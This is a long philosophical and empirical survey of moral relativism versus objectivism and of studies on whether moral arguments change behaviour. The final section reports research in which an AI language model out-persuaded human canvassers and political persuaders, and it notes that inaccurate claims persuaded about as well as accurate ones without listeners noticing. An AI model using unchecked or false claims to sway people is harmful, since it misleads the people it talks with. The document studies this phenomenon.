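One of Mackie's arguments against objective values doesn't depend on what would persuade every mind. Moral codes differ enormously between societies and periods. He thought the best explanation was that people come to approve of the way of life they take part in. People in a monogamous society approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. The rival explanation is that all these societies perceive the same objective values, but most perceive them badly. Mackie thought scientists usually disagree because their evidence is inadequate, but he found this a poor explanation of why people disagree about marriage.

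Mackie argued against objective values and concluded that moral claims are false. A relativist can use the same argument but hold that moral claims are true relative to ways of life.

Objectivists reply that many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. The usual example is a society whose members kill their parents before old age makes the parents frail, because they believe that people enter the next life with the bodies they had when they died. They may care about their parents as much as we care about ours. Bias explains other disagreements. As Enoch remarks in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, people tend to accept moral views that serve their interests, which may be why the poor tend to believe in the welfare state and the rich in property rights.

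These explanations surely cover many cases, but perhaps not all. Richard Brandt, a philosopher who did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s, reported that Hopi children tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that they soon died, and that adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, but didn't find one. If he was right, the Hopi adults accepted the facts about the birds, as Victor does about the dog, but judged the treatment differently from most of Brandt's readers.

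But a single visitor may easily miss a belief that nobody thinks to mention. People can also agree that an animal is in pain while picturing that pain more or less vividly. Most shoppers, for example, know roughly how battery hens live but would be upset to watch them for an hour.

Enoch adds that the argument from disagreement may be self-defeating. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether disagreement undermines objectivity, so if persistent disagreement shows that a question has no objective answer, this question doesn't have one either. That is a problem for anyone who thinks disagreement alone is enough to rule out objectivity. It is less of a problem for Mackie, who argued that people disagree about morality because they live differently. Philosophers don't seem to disagree about metaethics for that reason.

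The argument from disagreement gives some support to relativism and error theory. How much support depends on how many disagreements would remain if everyone were informed and impartial, which nobody knows. Imaginary dissenters like Caligula don't strengthen the argument, because objectivists already accept that a possible mind could be wrong about morality forever.

### Talking past each other

Relativists have trouble explaining what happens when Anna and Victor argue about whether an act is wrong. *What Is Moral Relativism?* (Harman, 1978) illustrates the problem with a suggestion that Brandt once made and later dropped, that someone who calls an act wrong means that she would feel bound not to do it if she were normal, unbiased and aware of all the facts. On this account, Anna is predicting her own feelings and Victor is predicting his. Both predictions could be correct, so the two would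 not be disagreeing. But they think they are, and they seem to be right.

A relativist might insist that the two judgments really conflict and that both are correct. Harman points out that this looks worse, because calling a judgment correct normally means agreeing with it, so someone who agrees with both Anna and Victor seems to disagree with himself.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons sharpened the first problem in "New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth" (1991). They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. The inhabitants call it "water". When they say "water isn't H₂O", they aren't contradicting us, because their word refers to their liquid.

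Horgan and Timmons imagined a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to guide action and criticise each other. In their example, our use of "right" ultimately follows whatever has the best consequences, while on Moral Twin Earth, where people feel more guilt and less sympathy, it follows certain strict duties. If moral words worked like "water", a Twin Earther who said "it's wrong to lie, even to save a life" would be talking about a different property from the one we call "wrong". But most people feel that the people on the two planets disagree about what is right.

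The example was aimed at realists who thought moral words name natural properties the way "water" names H₂O. It works equally well against a relativist who makes each planet's moral code part of the meaning of that planet's word "right".

The relativist's best answer borrows from the philosopher Charles Stevenson, who distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people who each say "I'm having the last ticket" aren't contradicting each other about any fact, but they both want something only one of them can have. Likewise, Anna wants Victor to leave the dog alone, and he wants to go on tormenting it. Harman thought people can often settle conflicts like this better by bargaining than by looking for evidence.

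This explains why they quarrel, but it doesn't explain as well why each thinks the other is mistaken, or why Anna might worry that she is the one who is wrong. Stevenson took the problem as support for a form of expressivism, and a relativist who uses attitudes to explain disagreement has moved much closer to that view.

### Relative to what?

Paul Boghossian doubts that relativists have a coherent position. His *Relativism about Morality* starts from the same comparison with physics that Harman uses. After Galileo, physicists replaced "moves" with "moves relative to a frame of reference". A moral relativist similarly wants to replace "right" with "right relative to F", and has to say what F is.

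F could be the circumstances of the act. Whether you should stop for a stranded motorist depends on whether anyone else is around and whether you are rushing to a hospital. Such claims are often true, but they don't get rid of absolute moral facts. "Everyone ought to stop in circumstances C" is as absolute as "everyone ought to stop", so anyone who finds absolute moral facts mysterious should find both claims equally mysterious.

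Or F could be a moral code. Then instead of saying that it is right to educate girls, we say that it is right according to our code and wrong according to the Taliban's. The Taliban can agree with this. Boghossian concludes that such statements only describe what various codes permit, and that someone who makes only these statements has stopped making moral judgments. He compares this to phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things gave off. "Phlogiston according to theory T" isn't a kind of phlogiston. A frame of reference is different because it isn't a theory of motion.

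Harman has a partial answer, because on his account someone who makes an inner judgment also endorses the reasons it refers to. When Anna says "you ought to stop", she isn't describing her code as an anthropologist would. But then her endorsement is what makes it a moral judgment, and the accompanying relative fact, which Victor can accept, seems to add very little to it.

The relativist could add that everyone ought to follow their own society's code. This sounds like morality, but it is an absolute principle of the kind that Boghossian's first option leaves in place. It also raises awkward questions, several of which Kagan discusses in *Relativism*. Someone may be American, a Hindu and a member of the Mob, and these groups' codes will sometimes conflict. Most codes are also meant to apply to more than their own members. If one society holds that white lies are permissible and another that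 all lies are forbidden, each is making a claim about everyone. A relativist who thinks each rule binds only its own society has to say that both codes are mistaken, although people often become relativists to avoid calling other societies' moralities mistaken.

### Enoch's tests

Enoch thinks that most people who call themselves relativists aren't, and he offers three tests to show them.

The first argument in David Enoch's "Why I Am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)" starts with a joke borrowed from Christine Korsgaard. A child says he's glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the only thing wrong with spinach, for him, is that he dislikes it. It isn't funny when a woman says she's glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, and that's false. Nor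 is it funny when a man says he's glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong.

In his second test, Enoch asks what a disagreement feels like to the people having it. He thinks arguing about abortion feels like arguing about the causes of global warming, not about whether dark chocolate is better than milk chocolate. In the third test, he asks what would have been true if we had thought differently. Top hats would have been in fashion if everyone had worn them, but smoking would still have caused cancer if everyone had thought it harmless. Enoch thinks discrimination against women would likewise still have been wrong if everyone had approved of it.

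Most readers will probably agree with him about at least two of these, though surveys are better evidence of this than a philosopher's guess. But he grants that Catholic doctrine passes the tests for many Catholics, and that this doesn't make it true. The tests show that people aim at objective truth in moral talk, which Mackie accepted as the first premise of his argument that moral talk is always mistaken. The tests also do little to undermine Harman's later view, since he allowed that people may think they are making absolute claims when they aren't.

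These tests do count against crude versions of relativism, on which Victor's village could make tormenting dogs acceptable by voting for it. A more careful relativist can pass the third test by taking "wrong" to mean "forbidden by the standards we *actually* have". Even if we had approved of discrimination, it would still have been wrong, because the standards we now use to judge that imaginary case forbid it.

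### One fixed function

Yudkowsky's account of "right" works in this way. In *The Meaning of Right*, he distinguishes two ways of reading a word like "sexy". We can read it as a function with two places, one for the admirer and one for the person admired, so that the answer changes with the admirer. Or we can fix one person's taste and read the word as a function with a single place:

- two places: *Right(person, act)*
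- one place: *Right(act)*, with the criteria fixed in advance

Yudkowsky treats "right" as a one-place function, with the word standing for the enormous calculation he uses to judge what to do. Suppose somebody slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. If "right" were a two-place function, killing would become right for him, because the answer would depend on his new desires. Under his one-place reading, the answer still depends on whether anyone died, so killing is still wrong. He might kill people anyway, but something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

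Yudkowsky also thinks this answers G. E. Moore's open question. Moore argued that whatever natural property we identify with goodness, people can still sensibly ask whether things that have it are good. Yudkowsky replies that "right" and "what my big calculation favours" refer to the same thing in different ways, but that this isn't obvious because nobody can write out the whole calculation.

Since the calculation includes any argument that would change Yudkowsky's mind, one reader asked what changing his mind means. If it means changing what he would do, morality is whatever he would want after thinking everything through. If it means getting him to agree that an act is moral, we still don't know what he would be agreeing to. Yudkowsky also has to distinguish good arguments from pills, since both can change what he wants. He says the calculation itself determines what counts as an argument.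 This is consistent, but it means nobody can check the calculation from outside.

Other minds may use a different calculation. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a species that cares above all about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but they are sure that heaps of 23 and 29 are. Their ancestors followed a Great Leader who proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and everyone now knows that he was wrong. A nuclear war between two countries over heaps of 1,957 ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

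The story never gives the rule, but readers worked out in the comments that the correct heaps are the prime ones. Neither the leader's 91 (7 × 13) nor 1,957 (19 × 103) is prime. The pebble-sorters' "Heap Relativists" say that opinions about heaps are only fashions. They are wrong, because 91 wasn't prime even when everybody admired it, but they are right to warn that an artificial intelligence might build heaps of 8. The other pebble-sorters think this is absurd, since anything that clever would see that 8 is incorrect.

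Yudkowsky agrees with Enoch about the pill and with the relativist about the pebble-sorters. On his account, a pebble-sorter who calls a heap of 13 "correct" isn't disagreeing with us about morality. We can agree that 13 is prime and not care.

### Relativism under another name?

Several readers of *The Meaning of Right* thought that Yudkowsky had just restated relativism. One imagined Bob, whose deepest standard is to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and Sally, whose deepest standard is to follow rules that any rational agent could will for everyone. This reader argued that if neither would change their standard after hearing every fact and argument, Yudkowsky can't call either standard better without using his own. Another reader said that the theory makes morality relative either to the species or to the individual, and that Yudkowsky hadn't settled which.

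Yudkowsky answers that human beings are psychologically so alike that their calculations probably overlap a great deal. He thinks it reasonable to doubt that any present moral disagreement between neurologically intact people is unresolvable. This may be true, but it is a conjecture about human psychology. If it is false, Anna and Victor are back to talking past each other, each saying something true with the word "wrong".

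The charge is partly right, as the two minds that divide by five and by seven show. Each mind is correct about its own remainder, and taking a pill could not change that. But neither number is the *true* divisor, and neither mind has overlooked anything.

In the same way, "cruelty is wrong" is true on Yudkowsky's account whoever the cruel person is and whatever he wants. It applies to Caligula and to Harman's contented killer, and it would remain true if everyone came to enjoy cruelty. Relativists usually deny at least one of these things. On Yudkowsky's account, speakers can differ in which claim they make with the word "wrong". Kagan sees little point in arguing about whether to call relative moral facts objective, because "objective" can mean either that there are right answers or that the answers don't depend on anybody's mind. On Yudkowsky's theory, there are right answers that don't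 change when minds do, but human minds determine which questions we are asking.

Enoch thinks a pebble-sorter who let a child drown to save a heap of 13 would be missing something. Yudkowsky can sincerely say that letting the child drown would be wrong, but he can't say that the pebble-sorter has overlooked a fact it had any reason to care about. Moral Twin Earth is also awkward for his view. It's easy to accept that pebble-sorters aren't talking about morality, since they use "correct" to describe heaps, but much harder to accept this about Twin Earthers, who use "wrong" to blame people for lying and murder, as we do.

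### What gives anyone the authority to say "Stop"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to theories on which values depend on what people care about, but he thinks they may leave something out. He imagines finding a group of bored men beating up a homeless man in an alley for fun, and telling them to stop. He would feel that he was speaking with an authority that binds them even if they laugh at him. He would be doing more than reporting his dislike of what they are doing, threatening them, or advising them that they'd regret it if they understood themselves better.

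If there are only agents with different values, this authority has no obvious source. Carlsmith imagines a person and a paperclip maximiser reaching an empty planet together. The person wants to build a utopia there, the maximiser wants paperclips, and neither will compromise, so they fight. If no values are correct independently of both of them, the person seems to be imposing her will on the maximiser just as it is trying to impose its will on her.

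Carlsmith points out that the natural response, adding objective values, doesn't supply the authority by itself. If pleasure is objectively the only thing worth pursuing, the men in the alley are making a mistake, and Carlsmith can tell them so. But a man who refuses the chemotherapy he needs, or never saves for his old age, may also be making a serious mistake, and this doesn't normally entitle anyone to order him about. Showing that someone is wrong about what is valuable doesn't by itself show that he is under an obligation.

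A realist can say that the objective facts include obligations as well as values, so that the homeless man has a claim on his attackers that the cancer patient's friends don't have on the patient. This gives the right verdict in both cases, but it doesn't explain what an obligation is or why it binds people, which Carlsmith thinks is surprisingly difficult to do on any theory.

His own tentative suggestion, which is closer to Harman's, is that agents who want very different things still have reason to commit to norms that let each pursue their goals without constant fighting. On this view, someone who tells the men to stop speaks for those norms as well as for himself, and treats the men as members of a community they could still rejoin. Unlike Harman's agreement, these norms depend on what agents have reason to commit to, so they could cover people who have never agreed to anything.

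It would still have less force for someone so powerful that he gains nothing from other people's cooperation. Carlsmith admits that it doesn't fully capture what he would feel in the alley. It fits Anna's case even less well, because the dog can't commit to any norms or offer Victor anything in return for following them.

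## What people believe about moral objectivity, and whom moral arguments move

Enoch expects most people to discover, when they look at their own reactions, that they already treat morality as objective. Mackie's error theory also depends on people treating it that way. Psychologists have been testing whether they do for about twenty years, usually by describing two people who disagree about an act and asking whether one of them has to be wrong. Separate experiments test whether moral arguments change what people do. This is a different question, because Victor could believe that cruelty is objectively wrong and still torment the dog, and a convinced relativist could read an essay about factory farming and stop buying chicken.

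### When two people disagree

In 2008 Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked people about statements of fact, ethics, social convention and taste. One ethical statement was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, and one statement about convention was that wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong. Goodwin and Darley combined two measures, which Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo (2014) describe in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*. Participants first said whether each statement was true, false or an opinion. Later they learned that somebody disagreed with them, and said whether that person was wrong, they themselves were, or neither was.

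Participants treated the ethical statements as more objective than conventions or tastes, and only somewhat less objective than facts. In the ethical cases, 70% said a person who disagreed with them was surely mistaken. But the answers varied a great deal. Participants were more objectivist about beliefs they held strongly, and they mostly treated abortion and assisted suicide as matters of opinion.

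Other early studies found similar results. Shaun Nichols described to participants an argument between John, who says it's okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred, who says it isn't. About 78% said that one of them was right and the other wrong, rather than that there was no fact of the matter. When Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues asked children a similar question about hitting and kicking, all the five- and seven-year-olds and 94% of the nine-year-olds said that only one side could be right.

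Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that these results depended on who was disagreeing. An American may think anyone who denies that January is a winter month is mistaken, until she remembers that January is a summer month in Australia. Perhaps people also treat moral claims as absolute only while they are thinking about people like themselves.

The researchers gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York two short cases. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case a classmate thinks the act is wrong and a second judge thinks it is permissible. Depending on the group, the second judge was:

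- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college who likes watching football;
- a Mamilon, from an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture and very different values; or
- a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe (a close relative of the paperclip maximiser).

Students then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The average rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

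The other five studies dealt with possible explanations of this pattern:

- **American manners.** Perhaps American students just think it rude to call foreigners wrong. But 151 students in Singapore gave answers in the same order, although the second judge's identity explained only about 4% of the variation there, compared with 16% in New York.
- **Carelessness.** People might drop the distinction if they noticed they were making it. The researchers showed 61 students in Charleston all three judges side by side, and the averages were still 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7.
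- **The agent's background.** For another 118 students, the killer and the stabber were either American or Algerian. This made no overall difference, while the identity of the judge still did.
- **Relativism about everything.** At Duke University, 88 students considered a classmate and a Mamilon who disagreed. When the dispute was about robbing the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, or about breaking a promise to take a sick child to surgery, the average was 3.3. When the Mamilon thought that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, it was 5.5.
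- **Excusable error.** Students might have meant only that the Mamilon's mistake was understandable. So the researchers asked 90 more students either whether one belief must be *incorrect* or whether one judge must lack *good reason* for it. On the first question, the moral cases averaged 2.9 and the factual ones 4.7. On the second, the order reversed, with 4.4 for the moral cases and 3.0 for the factual ones.

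If these students were relativists, it is odd that they were more willing to say that somebody lacked a good reason in the moral cases than in the factual ones. If robbing the Red Cross is permissible by Mamilon standards, and those standards make a Mamilon's moral judgments true, then he seems to have an excellent reason to think it permissible. The students may have been reluctant to call the Mamilon's judgment incorrect even though they had no settled view of what would make it correct.

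Individual answers also varied widely. In the first study, ratings of the Pentar case had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, so many students must have been well above or below the mean of 3.2. A difference of culture also isn't always enough to make people relativists. In the question Nichols used, which Beebe (2021) quotes in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, John and Fred already belonged to different cultures. Sarkissian and colleagues deliberately made the other culture vivid, which may explain why their participants responded differently.

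### What the Mamilon thinks happened

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, tested a simpler explanation. You might suppose that a Mamilon who hears about the stabbing imagines a ritual to which the victim agreed, or that a Pentar doesn't know that knives hurt. The two judges would then be thinking of different acts, and even an objectivist could say that each was right about the act he had in mind.

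They repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and got much the same pattern, though with higher ratings throughout:

| Average agreement that one judge must be wrong (1–7) | Fellow American | Mamilon | Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, New York | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, Charleston, all judges side by side | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Sousa and colleagues | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

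They then asked participants about their assumptions, including whether the second judge understood that the passer-by didn't want to be stabbed or, in the killing case, that Americans don't like to be killed. Average agreement that the judge understood this was 5.7 for the American, 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar.

People made different assumptions about the distant judges, but this explains only part of the effect. When Sousa and colleagues adjusted for the two assumptions they had measured in every group, the gap between the American and the Mamilon shrank from 0.9 points to 0.7, and the gap between the American and the Pentar from 1.5 to 1.1. They suggest that participants may also have made other assumptions. That is plausible, but much of the gap could still reflect real relativism.

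Their redesigned experiments are better evidence. They told 244 people that the victim was innocent and stabbed against his will, or that the murdered child was healthy. The second judge now thought the act was not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong", so participants could not assume he was just misreporting American opinion. With these changes, 82% of participants said that only the critic of the act was correct when the second judge was American, 74% when he was a Mamilon, and 53% when he was an alien.

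Sousa and colleagues suspected that the figure for the alien was low because they had described it as unable to feel pain or pleasure. In the next experiment the alien still felt nothing itself, but they varied whether it knew that human beings hate being stabbed because it hurts. When it knew this, 70% of participants said that only the human critic was correct, compared with 48% when it didn't. Most participants were therefore willing to call a creature mistaken about morality when it understood the victim's pain but felt none of its own, which is roughly what realists say about the coherent Caligula. But 23% said that both were correct, and the remaining 7% that there was no truth of the matter.

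### What the questions measure

Beebe argues that most of these experiments don't measure belief in objective morality. He uses an example like two people in London disagreeing about which side of the road to drive on. One of them must be wrong, but only because of a British convention. A cultural relativist would also say that one of two children at the same school is wrong about kicking, because their shared culture forbids it. At best, he thinks, the questions measure whether people believe both sides could be right, but leave open what would make one side wrong.

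The objection also applies to the redesigned experiments with the Mamilon and the alien, since the stabbing takes place in America. A relativist who judges acts by the standards of the place where they happen could say that only the American critic is correct, wherever the other judge comes from.

Sousa and colleagues avoid this problem in their last experiment, where a cultural relativist has no way to give the objectivist answer. In a story set in the Amazon, Baako, a Mamilon, kills his healthy child because he finds the child unattractive, and Mamilon custom allows it. An outsider says that the killing is wrong "independent of any prevailing cultural norms", and 92% of participants agreed with the outsider. When Baako instead stabbed an innocent man in the arm to show his power, 81% agreed with the outsider.

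When the child was dying of a painful disease, agreement with the outsider fell to 37%. Sousa and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that people become objectivists about harm when they see it as unjust. But someone who thinks a mercy killing isn't wrong would also reject the outsider's claim, and could still be a firm objectivist, so the high figures for the unjust acts are more informative than the drop.

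Beebe thinks the experiments with disagreeing judges support relativism. He compares moral words with "I". When he says "I am an epistemologist", the sentence is true, but it may be false when you say it, because "I" now refers to you. If the content of "wrong" also changes with the speaker, a classmate and a Mamilon can both say something true about Horace. This account fits the New York results well, but it has an old problem of relativism. Two people who use "I" in this way aren't disagreeing, so on this account the classmate and the Mamilon wouldn't be either. Beebe wrote a few months before Sousa and colleagues published, and part of the pattern he wanted to explain may come from participants' assumptions about what the Mamilon knew.

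Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright designed new questions in response to doubts about the earlier ones. In a study published in 2020, they explained the competing views about moral truth to participants and asked them to choose among them, instead of inferring their views from a story about a disagreement. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought moral truth depends on both their own beliefs and their culture's.

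So people who choose between theories of morality tend to look like relativists, and people who react to a murdered child tend to look like objectivists. One method may be better, or people may have no single belief to find. *Folk moral objectivism and its measurement* (2019) separates the idea that moral truth is universal from the idea that it is independent. It reports that people who scored higher on universality were more punitive toward those who break norms, while people who scored higher on independence were less punitive. Uttich and colleagues compared a disagreement question with a true-or-opinion question in 384 Americans, and found that the two were related in different ways to belief in moral progress and in a just world.

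These results matter to philosophers who make claims about what ordinary people mean. If most people don't think that moral truths are objective, Mackie can't say that ordinary moral talk is always mistaken in assuming they are, and Enoch can't rely on his readers already being objectivists. But surveys can't show whether anything is objectively wrong, and Mackie would have concluded that the participants were mistaken even if all of them had been objectivists.

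### Why the answers change

In later work, Goodwin and Darley found that people think a moral claim is more objective when they believe that most others accept it. Telling participants that more people agreed also made them see the claim as more objective. This seems confused at first, because a popular claim can be false, and a relativist can learn that most people condemn murder without becoming an objectivist about it.

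Alisabeth Ayars and Shaun Nichols argued in 2020 that the inference can be reasonable, because agreement is evidence that a question has a single correct answer. In an invented example, ten people answer a yes-or-no question. One hypothesis is that such an answer exists and each person has a 90% chance of finding it. The other is that there is no common answer and each reply is like a coin toss. If nine people say yes and one says no, that result is about 20 times as likely under the single-answer hypothesis as under the coin-toss hypothesis. A five-five split is about 165 times as likely under the coin-toss hypothesis.

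Anyone who reasons like this is using a version of Mackie's argument from disagreement, and an objectivist could raise the same doubts about it. People may agree because they grew up with the same teachers and television programmes, so their answers aren't independent, or disagree because the question is hard. Ayars and Nichols also allow that some issues seem so clearly universal, or so clearly relative, that no amount of agreement would change people's minds about them.

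In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) propose that calling a moral claim objective signals that you won't tolerate disagreement about it, while calling it relative signals that you will. This would explain why people become more relativist about a distant tribe, because they want to seem tolerant, and more objectivist about a popular view, because fewer people would take offense.

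Their participants thought relativists were more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, had better moral character and would make better company, but that objectivists took morality more seriously. These impressions changed when participants agreed or disagreed with the person about a specific issue. Participants also changed their own stance to suit someone when Moss and colleagues asked them to answer in whatever way would impress that person.

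But in the most direct test, Moss and colleagues told participants that someone who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate their answers, and this had no detectable effect on whether they gave objectivist ones. The participants may not have cared enough about a stranger's opinion for it to affect their answers. Still, the evidence so far shows only that people know what their answers signal, not that they choose them for that reason.

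Believing that morality is objective might still affect behaviour. Uttich and colleagues mention a 2013 study by Liane Young and A. J. Durwin, who found that people were more likely to give to charity after being prompted to think of morality in objective terms. Young and Durwin gave them no argument for giving, so the study doesn't show whether a moral argument would have moved them.

### A lesson about meat

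Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested something much closer to one of Anna's arguments in "Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?" (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. They then collected 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what the students said they ate.

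In the meat group, 52% of purchases of $4.99 or more contained meat before the lesson, and 45% did afterwards. The charity group's figure was 52% both times. The lesson also seems to have changed opinions, since 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

This effect on everyday behaviour is real, and larger than a cynic about ethics classes would predict. But 57% of the students who had just studied the case against factory farming didn't agree with its conclusion. The receipts are less direct evidence of how many students were unmoved, because the same seven-point fall would appear if about one meat-eater in seven stopped buying meat on campus and the rest carried on, or if every meat-eater skipped about one meat meal in seven. An argument could therefore have a sizeable average effect while leaving most of its audience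 unchanged.

The researchers also said they couldn't tell which part of the lesson had worked. A student might have accepted the article's argument, copied a persuasive classmate, or watched the video and felt sick. Only in the first case would a moral argument clearly have changed what the student did.

### Reasons to give

Experiments with written arguments for charity separate these causes better. Schwitzgebel and Christopher McVey first tried philosophical arguments for giving, with little success. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then ran a contest to find one that worked. To test the entries, they gave participants a one-in-ten chance of winning $10 and asked them to decide beforehand how much of it they would donate. Those who read the winning entry, by Singer and Matthew Lindauer, gave about $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 in a control group. Given the odds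 of winning, the extra $1.40 had an expected cost of 14 cents per reader.

The winning entry explains that $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind from an eye infection. It argues that most of us would pay $25,000 or more to save our own child's sight, and that a foreign child's suffering must matter at least a thousandth as much as our own child's. This is a proper argument, with a moral premise that few readers would want to deny. But it starts from the reader's love for his own child, so it works the way Williams thought reasons have to work, and it would give Caligula nothing to reason from.

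Schwitzgebel, McVey and Joshua May later compared arguments with a story about a child helped by donations. The story and some of the arguments each raised giving by roughly $1 out of $10. Other arguments had less effect, so the choice of argument matters a good deal even within one kind of audience.

The largest recent effect on giving comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In its last experiment, 2,888 people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and others talked to an AI language model. A control group had a conversation about a neutral topic. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by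 about 21p.

The share of listeners who gave something was six percentage points higher for the AI than for the canvassers. Among those who gave, the AI's listeners gave about 13p more, so much of its advantage came from larger gifts from people who were willing to give. Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed the AI to offer concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This is a welfare argument at most, and it works on people who already care about children in need. When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on their donations.

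Experiments with a written argument test whether the same words persuade many people, while a good persuader in conversation can change the argument to suit each listener. Experiments with conversations therefore come closer to testing the weaker hope that for every person there is *some* argument that would persuade them. In two other experiments on British political questions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after a conversation with an AI. After a conversation with a human persuader, between 24% and 34% did, depending on the group the persuader came from.

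More than half of the opponents hadn't come round to the policy even after talking to the most effective persuader in the study. These conversations typically lasted only 14 minutes, and someone who held out that long might give way after a month. But changed opinions also tended to drift back. When the researchers followed up with people from these two experiments and a third like them five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale.

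Hackenburg and colleagues also fact-checked the persuaders' claims. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed people's opinions more, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. So even when listeners could in principle check the claims, an argument's persuasiveness was a poor guide to its accuracy.
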